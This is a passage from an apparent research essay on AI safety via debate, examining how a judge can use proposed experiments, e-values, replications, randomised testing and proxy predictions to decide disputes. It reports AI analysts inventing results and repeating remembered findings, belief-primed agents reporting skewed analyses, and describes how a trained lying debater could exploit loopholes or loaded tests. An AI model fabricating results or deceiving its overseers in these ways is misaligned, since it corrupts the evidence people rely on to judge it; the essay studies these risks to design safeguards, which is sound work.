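AutoCog's partisans also had less incentive to win than debaters would. They were instructed to favour a theory but weren't trained to win, and they faced no penalty when the arbiter dropped their theory. The researchers had fixed much of the procedure. An agent could choose the ratings, the number of experts and the experts' accuracy, but not the instructions to participants or the kind of choice participants made. These limits leave little room for a trick like doubling the training steps in a rerun, and designers of a debate could restrict their debaters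 in the same way.

### Can models design a test that separates rival claims?

AutoCog could simulate every proposed experiment before running it because the rival claims were written as programs. When nobody can write the claims that way, much more depends on how well the model designs experiments.

The chemistry benchmark from Kuroki and colleagues is the most direct measurement. For each of 200 simulated reactions, each model had five experiments to find the mechanism. The model chose the amounts of starting material, product and catalyst. After each experiment, it was told how well all 20 candidate mechanisms fitted the data so far.

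Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. All three beat two simple methods that ignored the chemistry. One method spread its experiments evenly over the possible conditions, and the other used a standard optimisation program. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 only matched the evenly spread experiments, and the small model Qwen3-32B did worse than both methods. With a weak model, a judge might do just as well by ignoring the proposals and sampling the conditions evenly.

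Kuroki and colleagues compare two answers about a catalyst that has to be activated before it works. Both answers listed the right candidate mechanisms. One proposed running the reaction with very little starting material, which would slow or stall a rival mechanism that needs an extra molecule of it. The other proposed adding some product at the start and said this might affect one mechanism but not another, but the product has little to do with how the mechanisms differ. A judge who checked only whether the debaters understood the dispute would have rated the two answers equally.

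Making predictions more specific didn't help much either. When the researchers told the models to reason in four explicit steps, the predictions of all nine models tested became more specific on average. Their success at finding the mechanism changed by −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. A debater could learn to write proposals that look rigorous without choosing better experiments, particularly if designers rewarded it for how its proposals read.

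The SCOPE benchmark, published in August in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can write complete research plans. Seven models received the problem and method from each of 300 machine-learning papers and planned the experiments. GPT-5.2 then marked the plans against the experiments reported in the papers. The average score was 14.8 out of 30, and the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 18.6. Models were better at deciding what kinds of experiment to run than at choosing the data, the methods to compare and the measures of success. Claude scored 4.6 out of 5 for planning additional analyses but only 2.0 for choosing datasets. Letting the models search the web made no significant difference for five of the seven and lowered GPT-5.2's score by 1.5 points.

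Low marks on this benchmark don't always mean a bad plan, since a model could lose points for a sensible experiment that the original researchers hadn't thought of. The models it tested are also old by now. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses that put AI's ability to direct its own research above a human expert baseline. In the paper's own test, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, though they mostly failed to pick better questions. That weakness matters less in a debate, where the debaters have already narrowed the question to a leaf claim.

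The newest models are therefore probably good enough to propose useful experiments in some fields, but none of these benchmarks gave a model a reason to propose bad ones.

### Can models recognise a good proposal?

A judge also has to choose among the proposals, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers' ratings of them, from 1 to 5, determined the right answers.

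The researchers found this hard too. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked through their disagreements in pairs and counted only the preferences they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences.

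The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and nearly all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each figure could be off by around ten points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so general progress in AI has evidently not carried over to this test.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 belong to the same set of 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it. A debate judge would always compare proposals about the same dispute, so the same-question pairs are more relevant here, although 18 is a very small sample.

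The result shouldn't be taken too literally, because the researchers' preferences are opinions and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Choosing a research project also involves judging what is important, whereas the choice between two reruns depends mostly on which result would be more informative. Still, it would be unwise to let a model choose an experiment just by reading the proposals.

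### Debates in which the judge can check something

Other researchers have given judges simpler things to check. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had debaters argue about a passage the judge couldn't see. A program compared each quotation with the passage and marked whether it was genuine. Debaters could still quote selectively, but the judge would know if they invented a quotation.

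*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage in such experiments shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. This is modestly encouraging for experiments that debaters propose, since those would also give the judge evidence it doesn't have.

The same paper, from May 2026, tests judges that can see everything. One model writes a program or solves a visual puzzle, a critic says whether the answer is right, and a weaker model judges it. The judge can work through the critic's objection itself.

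The researchers tried five pairs of models. In three of them, the judge scored 14 to 16 percentage points higher when it heard from a critic as well as the model that wrote the answer, mainly because it approved fewer wrong answers. The score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. One of these gains fell to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

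The pairs in which the critic helped differed from the others in two ways: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Reviewers read transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict and looked for signs that it had worked out the answer itself. In the three successful pairs, it had done so at least 78% of the time. In one of the other pairs, the judge, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20B model, did so 67% to 82% of the time without a critic. With a critic, it started summarising the critic's opinion instead of checking it, and the figure fell to between 16% and 31%.

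Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, but a weak judge might treat an experiment's result the same way. If B explains why a failed rerun supports B, the judge may repeat that explanation without comparing the result with what B predicted. One precaution would be to show the judge the result and the debaters' advance commitments first, ask for a provisional verdict, and only then let the debaters comment.

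Most of the critic's benefit came from its first message, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In a debate like this, a designer could reasonably cut the rebuttals and run the program on the critic's input instead. When the researchers tried the method on another set of programming problems, the debates also exposed errors in the answer key, where some official tests didn't match the task description. A judge who had only run those tests would have got a clear but wrong result, so the debaters need to be able to challenge the test as well as the program.

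People are easier to sway when they judge a debate without any way to check its claims. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story they hadn't read. In some debates, one side used rhetorical tricks such as jargon, padding, logical fallacies or repeated reminders of its first point. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers used only tricks that had changed the mind of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. An experiment could reduce this effect by giving the judge a fact that neither side wrote, but the same tricks might also influence which experiment the judge chooses.

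### A liar who chooses the experiment

None of these studies both trained a debater to deceive the judge and let it propose the experiments. The nearest case is the 2018 game with handwritten digits, in which the liar chose half of the pixels the judge saw. But the liar could see the whole image, so it knew what each pixel would show.

AutoCog would be a convenient place to start, because its simulated version already has a known truth, two advocates and a check on every proposal. Researchers could train one advocate to defend a false theory, and it would probably find some loopholes. AutoCog lets each advocate propose up to three experiments and runs the last one even if it fails the check, so an advocate could waste its half of the participants by submitting three useless designs. Jagadish and colleagues also point out that AutoCog doesn't verify that a theory's program matches its description.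 A dishonest advocate could describe a false theory, attach a program that works differently, and take the credit when the program predicts well.

A test closer to the debate proposal could use the dispute about the drop in accuracy. Researchers would train small text classifiers and cause the drop themselves, with bad data in some cases and bad preprocessing in others. Each case would have two versions that looked alike but had different causes. For each version, they would run the same ten possible tests twenty times each and store the results. The tests would include strong reruns, erratic ones that took little compute, useless ones such as reversing both changes, and loaded ones such as training for twice as many steps.

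When a debater ordered a test, the system would draw one of the stored results at random, so training the debaters over many thousands of games would need no further reruns. With 300 cases (150 pairs), the researchers would need 60,000 small training runs, or about 1,000 hours on one machine if each run took a minute. They would also know how often each test came out positive under each cause, and could compare this with what the debaters had claimed.

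One debater would defend the true cause and the other a false one, and each would earn its reward only from the verdict. The liar would know the real cause. The honest debater would know it in half of the games and have to work from the evidence in the rest, since a debater who is unsure may also avoid the strongest test. The judge would be a weaker model. The researchers would compare the share of correct verdicts under four rules:

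- no tests at all
- the judge picks from the tests that the debaters propose
- a neutral model picks from the whole list
- a program picks the test with the highest expected information gain, using the debaters' own predictions

About 250 debates under each rule would usually be enough to detect a rise in correct verdicts from 75% to 85%. The trend during training would be more useful than the final figures. If the judge's accuracy rose and then fell as the liar improved, the rule would be unsafe to train on, however well it had worked with untrained models. The researchers could also count how often the judge accepted a useless or loaded test from the liar, and check whether the honest debater learned to object.

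A fixed list of tests can't show whether a lying debater would invent a new kind of loaded test. To find out, the researchers would have to let the debaters write their own procedures and actually run them. That would be slower, and it would probably have to wait until the debaters had trained on the list.

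## When can the judge trust the result?

A result reported by the executor can mislead the judge in three ways. The executor may not have run the experiment the debaters agreed on, the result may be due to chance, or the experiment may have little bearing on the disputed claim even if it went to plan. The losing debater can raise any of these objections, so the judge should decide before the run what evidence would answer them.

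### Did the executor run the agreed experiment?

AI systems doing this kind of work have sometimes made up results. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI analysts test three hypotheses, each on its own dataset, in 4,946 runs. In pilot runs, some analysts wrote confident reports of results they had invented, and others repeated a published finding they remembered from training without analysing the data. So the researchers had another AI system audit the full transcript of every run, including the code and its output, and it rejected a third of the runs.

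The auditor rejected 23% of runs when the analysts' instructions were neutral and 57% when they openly encouraged the analyst to hunt for support. For analysts running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 5% to 48%. The auditor ran on the same model, so it may have missed the kinds of mistake that model tends to make. Newer models may well do better.

A judge therefore needs the logs as well as the report, and a written procedure to compare them with. For Rerun 2, which retrains the full model without the new data, the procedure would specify the data files, the version of the preprocessing code, the number of training steps and the random seeds. It should also cover what happens if a run crashes, because an executor who may restart any run that looks wrong can also throw away an unwelcome result.

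Logs show what the executor did, but not whether the method works. Planting mislabelled items in the old data and then removing them, as suggested earlier, is a positive control, which checks that the procedure can detect a real recovery. A negative control checks that it doesn't find a recovery where there shouldn't be one. The executor could leave the new data in and remove the same number of randomly chosen items from the old data. If accuracy still recovers, something other than removing the new data is raising it.

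A second run helps most when it can't share the first one's faults. The judge from earlier was 90% confident in A, allowed a 10% chance that Rerun 2 had loaded the new data by mistake, and then saw accuracy stay low, which reduced confidence in A to 57%. If another executor writes its own code from the same procedure and also gets a low result, that confidence falls to 16%. If the second executor instead reuses the first one's script, including any fault in it, confidence falls only to 48%.

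### One dataset, many answers

An executor who runs the experiment correctly still has to turn the data into an answer. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), 29 teams analysed the same football records to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant bias. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to nearly three times the odds.

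Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They described the effects as ranging from large and negative to large and positive. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, replied that nearly all the effects were tiny, with 90% of the standardised estimates between −0.037 and 0.037. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. A judge who looked only at statistical significance would therefore have seen far more disagreement than one who looked at effect sizes.

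The newest evidence is a little more reassuring for a judge who needs only a verdict. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies, and at least five analysts reanalysed each claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion and 2% reported the opposite effect. The rest found no effect or were inconclusive.

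Some of the disagreement comes from vague questions. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, another multi-analyst study, cites a re-analysis of the red-card project that identified four interpretations of the project's research question. A narrow leaf claim should reduce this problem but won't remove it. Bertran and colleagues told every AI analyst exactly which quantity to estimate, and on one dataset the runs that passed the audit still differed on the direction of the effect.

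An AI executor can also favour one side without anybody telling it to cheat. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents a short statement of belief, for example that immigration strengthens or weakens support for welfare, and asked them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human teams who disagreed about immigration. A smaller gap appeared even when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and welfare attitudes.

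Reading the final reports would rarely have exposed this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and the gaps between agents with opposite beliefs come from those reports alone. Panels of human experts reviewed a sample of 40 reports, and a majority of each panel passed 78% of them. The agents' full records show how the gap developed. Results were nearly identical in the first round, then diverged as the agents chose which models to try next, and diverged further when they picked one to report.

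Bertran and colleagues found that calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, so the effect of belief alone probably depends on the set-up. Keeping the debate from the executor would still be an easy precaution, since the executor doesn't need to see who predicted what. The judge should also have the analysis code written before the run and accept the first analysis that code produces. This leaves few choices in the accuracy dispute, but somebody still has to decide which saved version of the model to score.

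When nobody can choose the analysis in advance, the judge can check how unusual the reported analysis is. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would support a claim at least as extreme. They estimate it by having AI agents run many analyses. By this measure, 13.5% of the human analyses in the immigration project were among the most extreme 5%. Each agent's analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a hundred would cost the judge $168.

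### Winning by luck

Suppose B's claim is false, but each test that B orders has a 5% chance of coming out in its favour anyway. With one test, B will probably fail. If B can order 14 independent tests and needs only one success, its chance is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51 .$$

The usual correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that each test must meet a threshold of about 0.36%. But this requires fixing the number of tests in advance, and a judge who chooses each test after seeing the last result may not know how many there will be.

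E-values avoid this problem. Suppose A wants to refute B's claim. An e-value is a number, never negative, that the executor calculates from the result by a rule fixed in advance. Its average must be at most 1 if B is right. A large e-value is therefore evidence against B. The likelihood ratio from Rerun 2 is one example. If B is right, it equals 19 with probability 0.05 and 1/19 with probability 0.95, and the average is

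$$0.05 \times 19 + 0.95 \times \tfrac{1}{19} = 1 .$$

Each test is like a bet in which A stakes one unit and gets back the e-value. A then stakes everything it has on the next test, so after several tests it holds the product of their e-values. If B is right, A can't expect to profit from any of these bets, whatever happened in the earlier ones, so the product is still at most 1 on average.

This is also why the judge can stop at any time, as in Wald's test. Suppose A quits as soon as it holds 20 units, and let $q$ be its chance of ever getting there if B is right. Its average holding is then at least $20q$ but can't exceed 1, so $q$ is at most 1/20. A judge who rejects B's claim only when the product reaches 20 will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time, no matter when the judge stops.

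The guarantee depends only on the probabilities under the claim that A is trying to refute. In Rerun 1, which retrains a small copy of the model, accuracy recovers with probability 0.7 if A is right and 0.4 if B is right. If A exaggerates the 0.7 to 0.95, the average under B's claim is still 1. If A also misstates the 0.4 as 0.05, the average rises to 7.6 and the guarantee no longer holds. The judge should therefore check most carefully the probabilities that A attributes to B's claim.

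The guarantee also fails if a debater already knows how a test will come out. A debater that had seen a dataset during training could propose only the tests it knew would succeed, and the product would grow without providing much evidence.

### AI agents that test hypotheses in sequence

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this method into a system called POPPER, after the philosopher. One AI agent proposes a test of something that should hold if the hypothesis is false, and another carries it out. The result is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. POPPER then converts the p-value $p$ into an e-value with the formula

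$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1},$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 1/2$, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2. Two results of 0.01 give 5 each, or 25 together.

In one example, POPPER tested whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune-system protein. The first test found nothing, which left the product at 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth gave 0.00047. The product ended at 30.78, well past the threshold of 10 for a 10% error rate. (The formula would give about 61 for the three completed tests, so POPPER seems to have charged the third as if it had found nothing. This is a sensible way to stop anyone from hiding a bad result as a failed run.)

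Huang and colleagues measured the errors by shuffling the data so that every hypothesis was false. They used DiscoveryBench, a collection of hypotheses from several fields, and two sets of hypotheses about genes that regulate immune proteins. The table shows the share of false hypotheses each method accepted when the target was 10%.

| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
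| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| Likelihood ratios estimated by a language model | 15.2% | 1.6% | 18.0% |

POPPER accepted between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. Nine human specialists did about as well on the interleukin-2 set but took nearly ten times as long. Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent and that nobody stops early, which wasn't true here. In the last row, errors were far too common on two sets and unusually rare on the third, so a judge has reason to be wary of asking a model for likelihood ratios.

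The mathematics doesn't correct for a badly run test. When Huang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. In their error analysis, misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause of failure, at 36%, and invented results accounted for less than 1%. These models are old, but a judge using e-values still has to check each p-value before multiplying the e-values.

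### What replications have found

Repeating an experiment with new data is the most direct check on luck. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers. About 55% of the claims held up, or 49% when each paper counted once. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. Small samples in the replications don't explain this, because the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success.

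A judge shouldn't assume that half of all experiments in debates would fail in the same way. The researchers repeated only experiments with positive results, which journals strongly favour. In a sample of 200 papers, nearly 90% of the results were statistically significant. A debate wouldn't filter results like this if the executor had to report all of them.

When a replication fails, the original researchers often blame its design, as a losing debater would. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur et al., 2020) tested this explanation on ten psychology studies. The original researchers had objected to the earlier replication plans before anyone collected data, and nine of the ten replications had then failed. Ebersole and colleagues revised the plans to meet the objections and had experts review them. In one study with young children, for instance, they replaced pictures of caterpillars with frogs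 and used a larger screen. Laboratories then ran both the old and the revised versions, with 13,955 participants in total.

The revisions made almost no difference. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old plans and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Two of the revised versions gave a statistically significant effect and none of the old ones did, but only one of those two was clearly better than the old version. With ten comparisons, that could be luck.

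Ten psychology studies can't show how often objections are right in other fields. Still, specialists made these objections before seeing the results, which should make them better than most excuses. A judge who hears "the protocol was wrong" after a failed test therefore has some reason to start out sceptical.

### Choosing what to repeat

Few judges would have the resources to repeat every experiment, so one approach is to predict which results will fail and repeat those. Earlier prediction markets, in which researchers bet on replications, did fairly well, and their forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.58 on average. In *Many Labs 5*, the correlation was only 0.07, perhaps partly because just two of the 20 replications succeeded, so the outcomes the 31 traders were forecasting varied little. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*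 (2026) describes another effort to test whether people and machines can predict replication, part of the same programme as the 274 claims.

Within a single debate, the judge can calculate how much a repeat is worth. In the earlier example, the judge began at 90% for A and dropped to 57% after a low result from Rerun 2. An independent repeat would raise its chance of a correct verdict from 57% to about 90%. If a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 100 units and a repeat as a loss of 10, the repeat would reduce the expected loss from a wrong verdict by about 33 units. If accuracy had recovered in the first run, the judge would have been over 99% confident in A, and no single repeat could have changed the verdict. Surprising results that decide the verdict should therefore be repeated first.

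That rule would never catch an executor who makes up unsurprising results. Across many debates, the designers should also repeat some runs at random. If an executor misreports 5% of its runs, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one misreported run. The executor can't know which runs will be repeated, so it risks being caught whenever it misreports one, as with the single pixel in the photograph game. The random repeats also give an estimate of how often reports are wrong, which the judge needs for calculations like the one above.

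### A real result that pointed the wrong way

The third worry is that a correct, repeatable result may not bear on the hypothesis. POPPER's guarantee holds only if each test follows from the hypothesis. A gene's protein might bind to others in the interleukin-2 system, for example, without controlling how much interleukin-2 the cells make. POPPER uses a language model to reject tests that are too weakly connected to the hypothesis. Without this check, it accepted 34% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses instead of 8%. The check was slightly more lenient than human raters, passing 85% of a sample of tests when they passed 77%. In a debate, the opponent could argue that a test is irrelevant before anyone runs it, and argument can often settle that dispute.

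Sometimes neither side notices a flaw in an experiment. In the 1860s Louis Pasteur and the naturalist Félix-Archimède Pouchet disagreed about whether microbes could arise from non-living matter. Pasteur boiled yeast extract in sealed flasks and opened 20 of them high in the Alps, where he expected the air to carry few germs, and only one spoiled. Pouchet and two colleagues did much the same in the Pyrenees with an infusion of hay, and microbes grew in all eight of their flasks.

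In 1864 the French Academy of Sciences appointed a commission to settle the dispute between Pouchet and Pasteur. Pouchet's side withdrew because the commission wouldn't let them run all their planned experiments, and in 1865 the commission ruled for Pasteur. It was right that microbes don't arise from boiled broth, but it hadn't explained why they grew in Pouchet's hay infusions. In 1876 the botanist Ferdinand Cohn reported that hay carries a bacterium whose spores survive boiling and can grow once air gets in. Microbes could have grown in Pouchet's flasks however cleanly he worked, so repeating his experiment would only have made him more confident.

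Heat-resistant spores don't excuse all of his results. In an experiment he published in 1859, mould grew in a flask that received only air purified with sulphuric acid, but not in a flask left open to ordinary air. The open flask was in effect a positive control, so when no mould grew in it, he should have realised that something was wrong with the set-up.

The commission could have asked each side to use the other's liquid. Yeast extract would probably have stayed clear in Pouchet's flasks if he had handled them carefully, and hay infusion would probably have clouded in Pasteur's. That would have turned attention from the air to the hay. The physicist John Tyndall later eliminated the spores by heating the liquid several times, waiting between heatings for them to sprout into bacteria that heat could kill. If life had been arising from the hay itself, the pauses should not have stopped it.

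## What if the experiment is too costly or too dangerous to run?

Some experiments that would settle a dispute cost more than the whole budget, and a few could do more damage than a wrong verdict. Cost is the easier problem because the judge can run an experiment rarely and still get some of its benefits.

### Running the test one time in fifty

Suppose that retraining the full model without the new data takes 1,000 units, and the judge has a budget of about 20 per debate. Each debater states the probability that accuracy will recover. A random draw then decides whether the executor runs the test. The test runs with probability $p = 1/50$, so it uses 20 units per debate on average. If the test doesn't run, both debaters score zero. If it does, the judge scores both forecasts and multiplies the scores by $1/p = 50$.

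One suitable score uses the squared distance between a forecast and the result, counting a recovery as 1 and no recovery as 0. A debater's reward is its opponent's squared distance minus its own. Say the true probability of recovery is 0.9, A forecasts 0.9 and B forecasts 0.2. If accuracy recovers, A gains $0.64 - 0.01 = 0.63$. If it doesn't, A loses $0.81 - 0.04 = 0.77$. A's expected reward per debate is then

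$$\tfrac{1}{50} \times 50 \times (0.9 \times 0.63 - 0.1 \times 0.77) = 0.49 .$$

The two fifties cancel, so A expects the same reward as if the test always ran. B expects to lose 0.49 and can reduce that loss only by moving its forecast towards 0.9. Each debater therefore does best by stating what it believes. If both know the subject well, their forecasts should be close, and the judge can rely on them in the 49 out of 50 debates that have no test.

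Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011) that dividing by the probability has this effect for any score that rewards honest forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the situation to that of a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that are unlikely to be marked, unless those questions count for proportionally more when they are.

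The drawback is that rewards become very uneven. When the test runs, A gains 31.5 points or loses 38.5. The proof assumes that forecasters care only about their average score, but many people would not accept such a gamble. The judge's costs are uneven too. Over 100 debates it pays for two tests on average, but there is a 5% chance of five or more, so it needs a reserve of several thousand units.

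Rare testing also gives a noisier training signal. In this example, estimating A's average reward as precisely as one debate with a guaranteed test would takes about 117 debates, which include a little over two tests on average. Each experiment therefore adds less precision to the estimate. But the debaters have a reason to be honest in all 117 disputes, since any of them might be tested.

### Why every test needs some chance of running

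The method was designed for decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Forecasters predict what would happen under each possible action, the decision-maker takes the action that looks best, and the market cancels all bets on the others.

Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper shows how this can reward lying. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind and cancels the bets on solar, so the expert gains nothing for the correction. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance at all, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point.

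Now suppose the company takes the less attractive option one time in fifty and divides every score by the probability of the option it took. Correcting the solar forecast then gains the expert 2/9 of a point on average, whichever option the company favours. Lying about wind loses the expert 0.32 points on average, so the expert does better by being honest.

A judge choosing between several proposed tests faces the same problem. If it scores only the forecasts for the test it runs, a debater can gain by making the other tests look useless. In their 2014 paper, Chen and colleagues proved that when several forecasters take turns, the judge can give all of them a strict incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen, because "experts have no incentive to be accurate on actions that are never tested".

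Chen and colleagues point out that the judge can read the final forecasts before choosing the probabilities, as long as every probability is above zero and the scoring takes it into account. The judge could test one dispute in fifty when the debaters nearly agree and one in five when they are far apart.

But the debaters have to believe that the judge will run the test when the draw calls for it. Chen and colleagues note that a manager who promised to occasionally hire the slower of two developers would not be credible. Similarly, once both debaters have forecast 0.9, spending 1,000 units on the test looks wasteful, but a judge who always skips it will soon get careless or dishonest forecasts. It would be safer to have a program make the draw and order the test.

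Secret forecasts might make the random draw unnecessary. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that a fixed decision rule can keep forecasts honest if people submit them at the same time and can't tell what the others will say, because each person then thinks any option could still be chosen. The result also requires other technical conditions, and two debaters who have just argued at length could probably guess each other's forecasts.

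### When rewards have a limit

Chen and colleagues show that the largest reward a decision-maker might owe grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero, because each reward is divided by the probability of running the test. A fixed budget therefore sets a minimum probability. If a forecast can earn at most one point before this division and the judge can award at most ten, each test must have at least a one in ten chance of being run.

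Debate designs often limit rewards. In Kovařík and Carey's model, for example, a debater's reward must lie between −1 and 1. Designers might simply cut off anything beyond that range, but this would encourage exaggeration. Suppose B honestly forecasts 0.9 and A claims to be certain that accuracy will recover. When a test runs, A gains half a point if it is right and should lose 9.5 points if it is wrong. Without a limit, A expects to lose half a point per test. If the limit reduces the 9.5 to 1, A expects to gain

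$$0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.35$$

points, so false certainty beats honesty.

The designers could instead shrink all the scores until the largest one fits. Honesty is still the best strategy, but in the first example A's expected advantage over B falls from 0.49 points per debate to about 0.01. Anything else that affects the reward, such as a judge's preference for confident language, could easily outweigh that.

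Chen and colleagues assume that forecasters have no stake in which action the decision-maker takes, but a debater has a stake in the verdict because it normally gains a point for winning and loses one for losing. If B honestly forecasts 0.9, it concedes the dispute. Forecasting 0.2 instead loses it 0.49 points on average, but this is worth doing if it gives B at least a 25% chance of winning a debate it would otherwise lose. Designers could base the whole reward on the forecasts, or give the forecasts more weight, which would make the rare rewards even larger.

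### A cheaper test in place of the real one

If the full test is too expensive to run even once, the judge might be able to use a cheaper proxy experiment. In the accuracy dispute, the executor could train small copies of the model. Suppose the team has tested 20 earlier changes on both small copies and the full model, and the results matched 18 times. The judge might then assume that the two agree 90% of the time. Suppose also that one run of a small copy has a 95% chance of correctly showing how small copies behave.

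A recovery in the small copy then has a probability of 0.86 if the data caused the drop in the full model, and 0.14 if it didn't. If the judge starts at even odds, seeing a recovery makes them 86% confident in A, compared with 95% after an equally reliable test of the full model. Training more small copies can raise the judge's confidence to at most 90%, because the doubt about whether small copies behave like the full model applies to all of them.

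At that point the judge should spend its budget on checking whether the proxy predicts the full-size result. The executor could train a medium-sized copy, or look more closely at the two earlier changes for which models of different sizes gave different results. B might help by arguing that both exceptions involved preprocessing, which would make the proxy much less reliable for this dispute than its overall record suggests. The judge can check that claim against the team's records. It should hear the argument before the proxy runs, as with any other objection to a test.

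Sometimes another team has already done something close to the experiment. If a neighbouring team adopted the new preprocessing months ago without the new data, the judge can easily check what happened to its accuracy. The debaters may already know such results and cite only the ones that help them, so the judge should ask for every case that might be comparable and let the debaters argue about which ones are.

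### Predicting the result instead

The easiest substitute is to have a model predict what the experiment would show. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict, from descriptions of two research ideas, which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Without special training, leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding relevant papers.

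Training on the recorded results of earlier ideas helps models predict which new idea will work better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), inexpensive models trained this way matched or beat frontier models. The records covered only language processing and came from public leaderboards, which contain some errors. The paper doesn't yet show how much the predictions would help someone choose what to work on.

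*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), from a team led by Amazon, tested language models' predictions against more than 2,600 records of AI experiments, which had taken over 171,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, about 66 hours per record. Giving the models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between their predicted rankings and the real ones by 0.27 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). When the models helped choose which experiments to run over several rounds, that knowledge increased the best improvement found by 15.8%, compared with 11.6% for knowledge from other settings. Across 13 models, adding such knowledge could help more than switching models or letting the same model reason for longer.

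For the accuracy dispute, this suggests that a neutral model should read the team's log of past training runs before making predictions. The judge also needs to know how often the model's predictions are right. If the model is right 80% of the time, whichever side is correct, its prediction should move the judge from even odds to 4 to 1 for the side it favors.

The designers can estimate the model's error rate by having a random sample of the tests run. If the executor runs one test in fifty, the designers can compare each result with the model's prediction and the debaters' forecasts. After 2,500 debates they would have about 50 comparisons, enough to distinguish a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is guessing.

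A model that predicts experimental results accurately on average can still do poorly on the disputes that matter most. A model trained on past experiments is likely to be worst at predicting a result unlike any in its records, and the honest debater may be defending an unusual claim. The judge should therefore let the debaters challenge the prediction, for instance by pointing to a past experiment that the model has misread.

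### Experiments that can do harm

If a test is dangerous, running it only rarely doesn't solve the problem. A 1 in 50 chance of running a test that would cause a disaster carries a 1 in 50 chance of disaster.

Kovařík and Carey briefly describe how to add dangerous experiments to their model. An ordinary experiment only gives the judge information, but a dangerous one may bypass the debate and directly set each debater's reward and the size of the debate's error. These values have no limits, so a dangerous experiment can do far more damage than a wrong answer and can be worth far more to a debater than winning.

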